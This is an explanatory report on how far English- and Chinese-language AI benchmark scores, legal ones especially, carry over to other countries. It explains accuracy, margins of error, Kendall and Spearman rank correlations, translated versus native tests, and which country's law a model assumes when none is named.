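# Whether English and Chinese AI benchmarks hold for other countries' laws, languages and local facts

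## What a benchmark score says, and what changes when the country changes

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, the training corpus, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the predictions improve. The model learns Austrian law from this writing rather than from a list of rules. How well it handles that law therefore depends largely on how much Austrian legal text the corpus contained and how often the same provisions appeared in it, unless the user or a search tool supplies the text with the question.

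Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers usually quote several benchmark scores when they release a model. Most of these tests are in English or Chinese, with material mainly from the United States or mainland China. Legal tests follow the same pattern. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) says that most evaluations use English-only tasks and ignore the many languages and jurisdictions of real legal work. A jurisdiction is a territory with its own law and courts, such as Germany, California or Taiwan. So a ministry in Vienna or a legal-aid office in Nairobi that sees a score of 80% on a legal benchmark has to work out how far that score applies in its own country.

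### How a score comes about

The most common scoring rule is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. A model that gets 320 of 400 questions right has an accuracy of 80%.

Even this simple count involves choices. In *LawBench*, a test of Chinese law (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a program searches the model's reply for the answer options and compares any it finds with the key. If it finds two options where only one can be right, it marks the reply wrong, even if the reply settles on the right one. Scores also need to be compared with pure guessing, which averages 50% on yes-or-no questions and 25% on questions with four options. A score of 60% on yes-or-no questions is therefore a weaker result than 50% on four-option questions.

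Overall scores are often averages of averages. In *LexGenius* (2025), another Chinese legal test, Liu, Luo and colleagues compute accuracy for each of twenty abilities, then average the abilities within each task, then the tasks within each broader dimension, so an ability with few questions can count as much toward the result as one with many.

Many benchmarks score free-text answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference text. ROUGE-L takes little compute, but it is a poor guide to legal correctness, because an answer that recites a statute but leaves out the word "not" scores almost as high as a correct one.

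Every accuracy figure also has a margin of error. The 400 questions are a sample of all the questions the test could have included, and a different 400 would have given a slightly different score. If *p* is the share correct and *n* the number of questions, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For 80% on 400 questions that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of about 4 points either way, or 76% to 84%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. Legal tests are often small. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), the best-known English legal benchmark, sets a minimum of 50 questions per task, and at 80% on 50 questions the margin is 11 points.

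The margin-of-error formula assumes that the questions are a random sample of the subject of interest, which they rarely are, and it accounts only for chance in the sampling. Adding ten thousand questions to a test of American law would shrink the margin to almost nothing, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about how a model performs on Austrian law.

### Language, law and local facts

Suppose a tenant writes, in English, that her landlord wants her out by the end of the month and that someone from the council has already been round. To help her, a model has to read English and apply the right tenancy law, which differs between the United States, Britain and Australia even though they share a language. It also has to know that "the council" in Britain is the local authority, which people there wouldn't think to explain.

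Language, law and local facts can change independently. Mainland China and Taiwan share a language, apart from the script and some vocabulary, but have separate legislatures, courts and codes. Switzerland publishes its federal law in German, French and Italian, so a question about that law can change language while its correct answer stays the same. Two cities in one country can share a language and laws but differ in local facts.

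A model's trouble with the language is worth separating from a gap in its knowledge of the statute, because the wrong answers look much the same but the remedies differ. Trouble with the language may call for translation or a different model, while a gap in knowledge may disappear once the model is given the statute. Language can also affect the result by itself. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* found that scores tended to rise with a language's syntactic similarity to English.

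Lawyers sort legal systems into families, but a country's family is only a rough guide to its law. In common-law systems, such as those of England and most of the United States, past court decisions are a source of law, and lawyers argue from precedent. In civil-law systems, which include Germany, France, mainland China and Taiwan, judges reason mainly from written codes and statutes. The two families differ in emphasis, and each uses both kinds of source. American lawyers spend much of their time on statutes, and China's Supreme People's Court publishes Guiding Cases, which *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes as authoritative references for courts across the country.

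A country's legal family indicates where a lawyer will look for a rule, but not what the rule is. French and German law both belong to the civil-law family, yet when someone sells a bicycle, ownership normally passes in France as soon as the buyer and seller agree on the bicycle and the price, and in Germany only when the seller also hands it over. England and America both have common-law systems, but the loser of an English lawsuit generally pays much of the winner's legal costs, while in America each side usually pays its own. Guha and colleagues point out that the relevant rule may differ even between California and New York. A model that has mastered one country's law has learned something useful about how other systems in that family work, but it can still get their rules wrong.

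Li, Ai and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *LexEval*. They sort legal ability into six levels, from memorization through logical inference to ethics, and believe the scheme could serve other countries because the levels are universal. They may well be right about the scheme, since every legal system requires people to remember rules and apply them. But the correct answers to the test questions still have to come from a particular country's law.

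### What the English and Chinese legal benchmarks contain

The older benchmarks set the pattern for later ones, and people still cite them. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) gathered seven existing English datasets for an earlier generation of models, which needed thousands of training examples for every task. "English" refers only to the language of the datasets. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists LexGLUE under the United States in a table of benchmarks by country, but four of LexGLUE's seven datasets concern European law: two use judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, one uses EU legislation, and one covers terms of service that may be unfair under EU consumer law. Anyone relying on a benchmark's label should therefore check the datasets inside it. The same table also includes tests from other countries,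 such as a Korean one and a Swiss one in five languages.

LegalBench followed in 2023, with 162 tasks from 36 sources, many of them handmade by lawyers. One task includes a short explanation that the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of model rules for American commerce, governs sales of movable goods, while the common law governs contracts for services and real estate. The model must then decide which of the two applies when Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50. The answer is the Code. Vienna has no Uniform Commercial Code, so this question of American law has no equivalent there. The exercise would still work fairly well there, because the prompt contains the rule and the model only has to identify a bike as movable.

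Nearly three quarters of LegalBench's tasks test interpretation, in which the model receives a contract clause or a privacy policy and must identify what it contains. Only five tasks test whether it can recall a rule unaided. A high overall score is therefore evidence of careful reading of legal English more than of knowledge of American law. Careful reading also seems more likely to carry over to another English-speaking country, though that is an inference from the make-up of the test, not a measurement. Guha and colleagues describe the benchmark as skewed towards American law and towards contracts, and say that this limits what anyone can infer about other jurisdictions.

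LawBench appeared a month after LegalBench. It has 20 tasks, in Chinese and on mainland Chinese law, and relies much more on statutes. In one task the model receives the number of an article and has to recite the text. In another it gets the facts of a criminal case, the charge and the article the court applied, and must predict the prison term in months, with partial credit for coming close. The correct answer is the sentence the Chinese court imposed. Translating this task could not make it a test of German sentencing, because a German court given the same facts would start from a different statute with a different range of penalties.

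LexEval is larger, with 23 tasks and 14,150 questions. Some questions come from older datasets or China's national qualifying exam for lawyers, and 18 legal experts wrote another 6,250. All but the four writing tasks are multiple choice. *PoliLegalLM* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese model for political and legal work, still uses LexEval.

Newer tests are harder or closer to legal practice. For LexGenius, Liu and colleagues wrote 8,385 multiple-choice questions based on recent exams and judgments, to lower the risk that models had already been trained on them. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the twelve models they tested, scored about 65%, compared with about 88% for a group of six legal professionals, though stronger models have come out since. Liu and colleagues included only Chinese law, arguing that mixing legal systems would dilute the test.

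*JurisBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on four successive stages of a Chinese civil case: naming the cause of action, identifying what the parties dispute, writing the reasons, and deciding the result. Leading models did markedly worse when they had to build each stage on their own earlier output, because early mistakes carried forward. They also remained weak at citing the exact statutory provision. *CourtReasoner* (2025) starts from US court opinions and has models argue both sides of a dispute. More than 60% of the outputs from frontier models contained invalid arguments. A good score on separate exam questions can thus overstate how well a model will handle a whole case, even in the country the test was written for.

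### Transfer of level and transfer of ranking

A score could carry over to another country in two senses. The level transfers if a model scores about as well in the new country as on the original benchmark, and the ranking transfers if the models keep the same order, even if their scores change. Either can happen without the other. If every model drops 20 points, the ranking has transferred but the level has not. If one model goes from 82% to 80% and another from 80% to 82%, both levels have held but the order has flipped, though on 400 questions a flip that small is well within the margin of error.

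The largest comparison across the two traditions so far shows how hard it is to infer either kind of transfer from existing tests. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning*, tested 12 models on 17 legal tasks, some Chinese and some English. They focused mainly on reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek-R1, from China, had a clear advantage on the Chinese tasks, while OpenAI's o1 did comparably well on the English ones. An earlier preprint under the same title, by Yu, Gan and colleagues (2025), covers nine models and gives scores for every task. Its 292 yes-or-no questions on the ethics rules for New York judges make a useful comparison with its 300 questions from China's national judicial exam.

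| Model | New York judicial ethics (rank) | Chinese judicial exam (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.5% (1) | 41.3% (8) |
| o1-preview | 79.8% (2) | 55.0% (3) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.1% (3) | 75.0% (1) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.0% (4) | 53.7% (4) |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 70.9% (5=) | 42.0% (7) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.9% (5=) | 50.7% (5) |
| o1-mini | 66.8% (7) | 25.9% (9) |
| GLM-zero-preview | 65.4% (8) | 48.7% (6) |
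| QwQ-32B-Preview | 64.7% (9) | 62.0% (2) |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are too old for the table to help anyone choose a model today, but the pattern is still of interest. GPT-4o comes first in New York and eighth of nine in China. QwQ-32B, a small Chinese model, comes last in New York and second in China. Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when two tests rank the models identically, −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For these two columns it is about 0.05.

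Some of the change in ranking is noise, since GPT-4o leads o1-preview by only two questions on the New York test. Some of it comes from the change of task. In the same preprint, the New York test has a rank correlation of about 0.79 with a test on US Supreme Court holdings, but only about 0.42 with a test on federal tax statutes. All of these figures are rough because they cover only nine models. Still, rankings can change between tests within one country, so the 0.05 should not be attributed entirely to the change of country.

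The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of language, law and local facts, because all three change together. The Chinese questions are about Chinese law, and nearly all the English ones come from LegalBench. To separate the effects, somebody would have to test the models on Chinese law in English, or on American law in Chinese. For a reader in a third country, the results are suggestive at most.

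One likely cause of the reversals is the training corpus. Xu and colleagues asked ten models to give the exact location of provisions in China's national statutes. The four Chinese-made models ranked highest, and the best of them found the right article 58.8% of the time. OpenAI's models scored far lower and often cited repealed or invented provisions. But the fourth Chinese model managed only 24.1%, so being developed in China does not guarantee a high score. The test also measures only recall, which local text in the corpus should help most, so the home advantage may well be smaller on tasks that supply the rule.

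Scores are harder to compare across countries than rankings, because two national tests are rarely equally difficult. GPT-4o falls from 80.5% to 41.3% in the table, but random guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no questions and much less on the Chinese exam. A lower score abroad may mean that the model is weaker there or that the test is harder. Having local professionals answer the same questions, as six did in LexGenius, provides a baseline for the model's score.

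Whether the ranking of models or the level of their scores needs to carry over to another country depends on the decision. A court administration that has already decided to buy a research assistant, and is choosing among three models, needs the ranking. If the order on an American benchmark held in its own country, it could pick the best model without knowing how many points each would lose. Only the top of the order matters for this choice, so a high rank correlation over thirty models is little help if the first two have swapped places. Someone deciding whether a model may answer tenants' questions without a lawyer checking the answers needs the level, because a wrong answer harms a tenant just as much when it comes from the best model on the market. A buyer who is free to reject all three models needs both the ranking and the level.

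## Checking whether a ranking of models holds in another language

The New York ethics test and the Chinese judicial exam ranked the same nine models in almost unrelated orders, but the tests differed in language, law and type of task. Other studies have compared more models under more controlled conditions. Some run the models on two tests in the same language, one translated from English and one written locally. Others compare test scores with votes by speakers of the language. Nearly all report a rank correlation, which is easy to misread, so it helps to work one out by hand first.

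### Counting reversed pairs

Kendall's rank correlation compares models two at a time. A pair agrees if the same model scores higher on both tests, and is reversed if a different model scores higher on each. The correlation is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs.

Suppose an English test ranks five models in the order A, B, C, D, E, and a Swedish test ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Five models make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. Two pairs (A and B, D and E) are reversed and the other eight are in the same order, so the correlation is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. It is often more useful to work backwards from a correlation τ (tau) to the share of reversed pairs, which is (1 − τ)/2. A correlation of 0.6 means that 20% of the pairs are reversed, and a correlation of 0 means that half are, which is about what shuffling the models would produce.

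The 0.05 for the nine models is a Spearman's rank correlation, which is calculated from how many places each model moves between the two rankings. For the five models above, it is 0.8. If C had instead jumped from third place to first, pushing A and B down one place each, two pairs would still be in opposite order on the two tests, and Kendall's figure would still be 0.6. Spearman's would fall to 0.7, because one long move lowers it more than several short ones. Spearman's figure is usually higher than Kendall's on the same data, so a 0.8 in one study and a 0.6 in another may reflect the same amount of agreement.

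With 29 models there are 29 × 28 / 2 = 406 pairs. A Kendall correlation of 0.89 means that the two tests order roughly 22 of those pairs differently. At 0.51 they order roughly 99 differently, almost one pair in four. Ties make these counts slightly inexact, and many studies use tau-b, a version of the measure that adjusts the denominator for models with identical scores.

### Translated and native tests in northern Europe

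*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) reports both of those figures, 0.89 and 0.51, from a single study of Nordic and Baltic languages. The study examined when a translated benchmark can replace a native one, which people write in the target language from local material. The translated benchmark was MMLU, an American collection of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school algebra to US history. Developers routinely machine-translate MMLU and treat the score as evidence of ability in the new language.

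The team tested 29 models in five languages. In each language, the models answered about 2,800 MMLU questions translated with DeepL, as well as native tests. The team also labelled each question as culturally sensitive if it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. GPT-5.2 did most of the labelling, and on a sample of 500 questions its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators 90.6% of the time.

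| Native test (number of questions) | Culturally sensitive | Kendall correlation with translated MMLU (95% interval) | Top 3 in common | Top 5 in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov: Swedish university entrance and health licensing exams (545) | 14% | 0.89 (0.78–0.96) | 1 | 5 |
| Exam-ET: Estonian school exams (1,614) | 45% | 0.88 (0.78–0.96) | 2 | 5 |
| INCLUDE: Lithuanian exam questions (534) | 69% | 0.87 (0.79–0.93) | 1 | 5 |
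| NRK-Quiz: quizzes from Norway's public broadcaster (3,600) | 86% | 0.85 (0.76–0.92) | 1 | 4 |
| DanishCitizenTest: citizenship and residence exams (668) | 95% | 0.82 (0.73–0.90) | 1 | 3 |
| INCLUDE: Estonian exam questions (224) | 17% | 0.72 (0.58–0.83) | 2 | 3 |
| SwedishFacts: people and events in Sweden (1,292) | 98% | 0.51 (0.25–0.74) | 1 | 3 |

Five of the seven correlations are between 0.82 and 0.89, which is far better agreement than the New York and Chinese tests showed. The Estonian INCLUDE correlation is lower, perhaps only because 224 questions give noisy scores. The SwedishFacts correlation is also outside that range.

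High correlations like these don't prove that translated MMLU measures anything specific to Sweden or Lithuania. Large models beat small ones on nearly every test, and that alone would make any two rankings similar. Earlier work, such as MultiLoKo, a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, had shown gaps between translated and local questions without accounting for the models' general strength. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tried to predict each model's native score from its size and its score on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, in the same language. They then checked whether adding the translated MMLU score improved the prediction.

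Size and reading ability accounted for 85.6% of the variation in Skolprov scores between models, and adding translated MMLU raised that to 98.4%. The translated test evidently measures academic knowledge that the Swedish exams also require and that reading ability does not capture. For the Danish citizenship exam, the share rose only from 95.1% to 96.0%, since there was little left to explain. For SwedishFacts, it rose from 35.3% to 38.8%, but a gain at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time (*p* = 0.242) even if translated MMLU added no information.

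Twenty-nine models is a small sample for this kind of analysis, and a few related models could produce a result by themselves. So the team repeated each regression 17 times, leaving out a different family of models each time. The improvement stayed significant in all 17 runs for Skolprov, Exam-ET, NRK-Quiz and the Lithuanian questions. For the Danish exam, it lost significance when any one of the Cohere, Llama or Qwen families was left out, and the Estonian INCLUDE result lost significance without Qwen. SwedishFacts showed no significant improvement in any run. Adding the models' English MMLU scores as a further control did not change the overall pattern.

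The share of culturally sensitive questions in a test doesn't predict the correlations very well. Thellmann and colleagues lean toward the view that rankings hold for general knowledge and fail for local knowledge, and they describe the translated test as more useful the more its content overlaps with the native one. But the Danish exam has a correlation of 0.82 even though it is almost as local as SwedishFacts, and NRK-Quiz passes every check even though 86% of it is culturally sensitive.

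The format may explain part of the difference. SwedishFacts is the only one of the seven tests in which the model has to write its own answer. Picking the right name from several options is easier than producing it, and how much easier may vary by model. Thellmann and colleagues say their design cannot separate the effects of format and content. The obscurity of the facts could also matter, because a citizenship exam covers things a state wants every newcomer to learn, which many websites repeat, while SwedishFacts covers particular people and events. That explanation is a guess, and testing it would take a multiple-choice version of SwedishFacts or an open-ended version of the Danish exam.

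The 0.51, whatever its cause, matters to anyone choosing a model to answer the public's questions. A tenant asking for help doesn't supply four answer options, and her problem may well depend on a particular local office or scheme. In that respect, her question is more like those in SwedishFacts than those in a school exam.

The study covers 29 models, all with openly available weights, so it leaves out the paid models that top most leaderboards. Its five languages all come from one part of Europe, and a different translation method could change the figures.

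### Why the best few models can still change places

The 29 models have between 0.4 billion and 123 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Thellmann and colleagues sort the models into four size groups of 7, 8, 7 and 7. Of the 406 possible pairs, 315 combine models from different groups and 91 combine models from the same group.

Two tests could agree about every pair of models from different groups, simply because bigger models do better, while the order within each group was random. About half of the 91 pairs within groups would be reversed, and the correlation would average 315/406, or 0.78. The two tests would look closely related, even though neither could be used to predict which of two similar models did better on the other. If the second test exactly reversed the order within all four groups, the correlation would still be 0.55, which is higher than the figure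 for SwedishFacts.

Buyers choose among a few strong candidates, and hardly ever between a model with one billion parameters and one with a hundred billion. The order of those few candidates barely affects a rank correlation computed over all pairs of models. Reversing the top three changes three pairs out of 406 and lowers a perfect correlation only to 0.985.

In the table, Skolprov and translated MMLU have a correlation of 0.89 and the same five models at the top, but only one model is in the top three of both. None of the seven native tests has the same top three as translated MMLU. Some of these differences in ranking must be noise. On a test with 545 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of more than 3 points either way, and leading models are often closer together than that. Whether the differences are noise or real, the buyer can't rely on the translated test to identify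 the best model for Sweden.

A translated test of general knowledge therefore seems good enough for drawing up a shortlist in these languages, at least among open models, but not for choosing a model from that shortlist. A buyer with six candidates can calculate the correlation for just those six, but six models make only 15 pairs, so reversing one pair changes the result by 0.13. The buyer would learn more by directly comparing the finalists' scores on local questions.

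Rank correlation also carries no information about the level of the scores.

### Culture-bound questions in a translated test

The cultural labels that Thellmann and colleagues used come from *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025). For that paper, 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject, and marked those that require cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. They marked 28% of the questions overall, 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science, technology and mathematics. One marked question is about the costs of a "Mom & Pop" business, an American expression for a small family-owned shop.

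Among the marked questions that depend on a culture, 86.5% depend on Western culture, and nearly three quarters of those require knowledge of the United States. Of the geographic labels, 64.5% point to North America and 20.4% to Europe. Asking these questions in Swahili therefore mostly tests what a model knows about the United States, not what it knows about Kenya or Tanzania.

Singh and colleagues then translated MMLU into 41 languages, with people checking or writing many of the translations, and ranked 14 models separately on the culturally sensitive and the neutral questions. Compared with the ranking on the whole annotated sample, they report an average shift of 3.7 positions on the neutral questions and 7.3 on the sensitive ones. These figures are evidently totals over all 14 models, not the shift of a typical model, because no model moves more than three places in their results for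 16 languages with human translations. In French, for example, eight models move a combined 13 places on the sensitive questions.

An average total of 7.3 places is about half a place per model. That corresponds to between four and seven reversed pairs out of 91, or a Kendall correlation of roughly 0.84 to 0.92. Agreement between separate sets of questions might be lower, since the whole sample includes the sensitive questions. But Thellmann and colleagues compared the sensitive and neutral parts of translated MMLU directly, on other models, and also found high correlations, from 0.91 to 0.94.

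Splitting the questions by cultural sensitivity changes rankings only modestly, which makes sense if both halves of the test come from the same American source. The shifts still follow a pattern. The small Qwen model fell by up to three places on the sensitive questions, while several models from Cohere, whose research lab led the study, tended to rise. But picking the culture-bound questions out of a translated MMLU cannot show how models handle Swedish matters.

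The same study shows that models' scores on a set of questions are only loosely related to how difficult the questions are for foreigners. Models scored higher on the culturally sensitive questions than on the neutral ones, probably because the neutral set contains most of the hard science and medicine. When Singh and colleagues used a smaller set with equal numbers of both kinds, models scored higher on the neutral questions.

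### Comparing test scores with users' votes

A native test may measure usefulness poorly, so some researchers check benchmarks against people's preferences. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, as part of a survey of 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that presented labelled test data in languages other than English.

Their counts show where testing has taken place. They excluded benchmarks that were only in English, but English was still the most common language, appearing in nearly a thousand of the papers because so many multilingual tests include it. Chinese, Spanish, French and German followed. Researchers in 148 countries wrote the papers, but China, India, Germany, Britain and the United States accounted for at least 40% of the output, and China's share grew from 10.4% in 2021 to 16.4% in 2024. Most of the benchmarks,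 61.4%, used text in its original language. News supplied 17% of the material and law only 3.8%. Many countries therefore have little or no testing on their own law, despite the large number of tests worldwide.

Wu and colleagues compared benchmark rankings with human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Elo system from chess. The team calculated Spearman's correlation between the ratings of 30 models in five languages and the models' ranks on several benchmarks. In Chinese, the correlation was 0.47 for machine-translated MMLU, 0.49 for the human-translated version from Singh and colleagues, and 0.68 for CMMLU, a similar test made of real Chinese exam questions.

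Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that translation isn't enough and that countries need their own benchmarks. They may be right, but this comparison is only weak evidence because it uses one native test in one language. With only 30 models, the approximate 95% intervals are also wide: 0.42 to 0.84 around 0.68, and 0.13 to 0.72 around 0.47.

In the same data, two *translated* tests matched the Chinese votes better than the native one did. They were ARC, which has school science questions (0.82), and MGSM, which has school mathematics problems (0.86). This suggests that being native is not the main reason a test matches the votes. Perhaps reasoning tests measure the general ability that voters reward, while knowledge tests measure something voters seldom check. The figures support little more than the conclusion that the native test did better than other tests of similar content.

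The models are also old and small. The largest had 32 billion parameters, several dated from 2023, and the ratings end on December 30, 2024. None was a paid model. A correlation among those 30 models is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, for the same reason that a correlation of 0.89 across four size groups is weak evidence about the best three.

Wu and colleagues note that people use Chatbot Arena largely for research purposes and that its voters may not represent the general population. In a sample drawn partly from the site, they found that writing tasks made up 30% to 45% of requests in each of six languages. Voters can tell whether a letter reads well, but few will check whether the statute it cites is still in force. A vote in Chinese may come from Taipei, Singapore or Toronto, so these ratings reflect a language community rather than a country.

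Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, came closer to asking the local public. Over 14 days they collected 12,890 votes from about 1,680 Basque speakers, most of whom had a university education and a high or native command of the language. Participants wrote their own prompts and judged the content and the language of the replies separately. Prizes for activity attracted some people who voted carelessly to win, and the organizers banned those they caught.

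Average scores on Basque-language tests agreed closely with the votes, with Spearman correlations above 0.80. The agreement was particularly strong for tests that people originally wrote in Basque. English tests on average had a positive but not statistically significant correlation with the votes, and Spanish tests had none, although most Basque speakers in Spain also use Spanish in daily life. The English version of BertaQA, a quiz with a section on the Basque Country, was an exception. On questions about local matters, it tracked the votes about as well as the Basque version did, and better than most English tests of general ability.

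The choice of models explains part of this contrast. All but two of the systems in the vote were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained by Sainz and colleagues. These versions differed mainly in how much Basque they were trained on, and training on Basque often made them slightly worse in English, so an English test was unlikely to rank them in the order Basque speakers preferred. English scores would probably predict that order better for models from different developers, which also differ in general ability.

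The two outside systems were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude scored higher on all nine Basque tests that the study reports for both, averaging 85.5% to GPT-4o's 81.5%. Voters preferred GPT-4o, which had an overall rating of 1188 to Claude's 1153, a gap larger than the margins of error. The vote isn't a definitive measure of quality, but even with a correlation above 0.80 and tests in the right language, the tests and the voters ranked the two best-known models on the list in opposite orders.

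The Basque figures also show that a ranking can mostly hold without revealing how far each model's score falls. On BertaQA's questions about the wider world, Claude scored 93.5%, GPT-4o 91.0%, the large Llama model with added Basque training 87.4% and the same model without it 83.5%. On questions about the Basque Country, they scored 80.5%, 74.8%, 77.7% and 53.5% respectively. Only one of the six pairs changed order (GPT-4o and the Basque-trained Llama), but the losses ranged from 10 points for the Basque-trained model to 30 for the original Llama.

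### Do Korean tests favour Korean models?

Many people expect models to do better on tests from their developers' own country, and the Chinese results in the previous section partly support this. South Korea is a good place to check because several large companies there build their own models. In October 2026, researchers at Seoul National University published a set of six tests with 9,396 questions. 서 (2026) reported the scores in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24. The article splits science into an easier and a harder part.

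| Area | Best foreign model | Best Korean model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | Claude Opus 4.7: 99.1 | Kakao Kanana 2: 95.4 | 3.7 |
| Harder science | GPT-5.5: 97.8 | Kakao Kanana 2: 88.5 | 9.3 |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.5: 96.3 | SK Telecom A.X 4.0 Light: 82.2 | 14.1 |
| Common sense | Claude Opus 4.7: 93.4 | LG EXAONE 4.0 32B: 69.8 | 23.6 |
| Literary context | Claude Opus 4.7: 98.8 | KT Mi:dm 2.0 Base: 86.7 | 12.1 |
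| Emotions in dialogue | Claude Opus 4.7: 79.2 | LG EXAONE 4.0 32B: 61.1 | 18.2 |
| Following instructions | Google Gemma 4 31B: 85.0 | Kakao Kanana 2: 76.6 | 8.4 |

Foreign models came first in every area. Their lead over Korean models was widest in common sense, where the model picks which of two nouns fits a blank. Guessing would score 50% on this task, so the best Korean model, at 69.8%, was only 19.8 points above chance.

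The comparison is uneven. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were flagship products from the richest AI companies, while some of the Korean models were small, and SK Telecom had already released a newer model than the one tested. But size can't fully explain the results, because Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, is about the size of LG's model and followed instructions better than every other model.

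The origin of the questions matters more for the claim about home advantage. *Constructing Korean Benchmark Suite for Reliable Evaluation of Foundation Models* describes three ways of making the tests: expert-reviewed translation with local adaptation, writing directly in Korean, and a mixture of the two. According to the research team's page at Seoul National University, five of the six tests started as English benchmarks. The team translated them by machine, corrected the translations and then adapted the details. Jessica became Jihui, dollars became won, and a scene of someone mowing a lawn became one of someone shining shoes. These five tests supply 7,141 of the questions, or 76%.

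Such changes make a mathematics problem read naturally to Koreans, but solving it still requires mathematics and Korean, and hardly any knowledge of Korea. Only the literary test started from Korean material. The team took passages from out-of-copyright works, removed an important noun from each and had the model supply it. Such works are likely to be in many training corpora, including foreign ones, so a score of 98.8% may partly reflect memorization.

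The Seoul results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that a model built in Korea will handle Korean better than the best foreign models. They provide little evidence about whether local models know more about their own country.

The evidence for that second version comes mainly from companies that sell models. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), on a model from the Korean internet company Naver, described a significant gap between models designed for Korean and the rest on all its Korean benchmarks. One of those benchmarks tests knowledge of Korean culture.

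SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a smaller lead for the company's newer model. On the common-sense part of an in-house test with Korean cultural content, A.X K2 scored 57.5%, about one point ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. That part has 496 questions, which gives a margin of error of more than 4 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The wide home advantage that Naver reported in 2024 had shrunk here to almost nothing against a strong Chinese model.

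The Basque study independently supports a local advantage in facts, though the advantage comes from the training text, not the developer's location. Further training the large Llama model on Basque text and English instructions raised its score by 24 points on questions about the Basque Country, but by only 4 on questions about the wider world. The trained model overtook GPT-4o on the local questions, but not Claude. A Korean model could gain in the same way from Korean text that foreign developers lack or neglect, and a foreign developer could close the gap by training on that text.

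None of the six Seoul tests covers law. A Korean court administration could conclude from them that the leading foreign models read and write Korean well enough to consider, but it would still have to check whether they apply Korean law to Korean legal questions.

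## Testing which country's law a model applies

A model answering a Korean court or an Austrian tenant can apply another country's law in two ways. If the question names no country, the model may assume the wrong one. The country it assumes when none is named is its jurisdictional default. If the question names the country, the model may still give another country's rule, which is called a substitution.

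Wrong defaults and substitutions need separate tests because they have different remedies. Adding the country's name to the question, whether the user or the software around the model does it, may fix a wrong default. It can't fix a substitution, in which the model applies another country's law even though the question already names the right country. Most single-country benchmarks can't detect wrong defaults. For example, a model that applies mainland law to everyone who writes in Chinese loses no points on a Chinese-language test of mainland law, but it would mislead a user in Taipei.

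### When the question names no country

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested which country's institutions seven models assume by default. Four of the models came from American developers and three from Chinese ones. They wrote 60 short prompts on taxes, work, health care, courts and other public matters, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", with nothing that pointed to a country. Each prompt had an English and a Chinese version.

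They also varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. One version had no system prompt, one told the model to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely, and one told it to give only its best answer. That makes 60 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 replies. An annotator who reads both languages labelled each reply by the country whose institutions it mainly relied on. For example, a reply based on the IRS, the American tax agency, counted as American. Replies that compared several countries or gave only general principles got other labels.

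The table pools all seven models and leaves out the "helpful assistant" prompt. With that prompt, about the same share of English replies applied US law as with no system prompt (25%), but fewer compared several countries (28%) and more stayed general (45%).

| System prompt and language | US law | Chinese law | Another country | Several countries | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
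| None, Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Single answer, English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Single answer, Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

Requiring a single answer tripled the share of English replies that applied US law, mostly by replacing replies that had compared several countries. It hardly changed the share of Chinese replies that applied Chinese law, which was already above half. For an English-speaking user in Nairobi, that instruction could turn a cautious comparison into a confident account of US rules. Asking for a direct and concise answer, as the "helpful assistant" prompt did, had no such effect.

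The language of the prompt mattered far more than the developer's home country. Across all three system prompts, the American models relied on US law in only 0.7% of their Chinese replies, and the Chinese models relied on Chinese law in only 3.3% of their English ones. Under each system prompt, all seven models relied on US law more often in English and on Chinese law more often in Chinese. The rates varied between models, with GPT-5.4 relying on US law in 25% of its English replies and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%.

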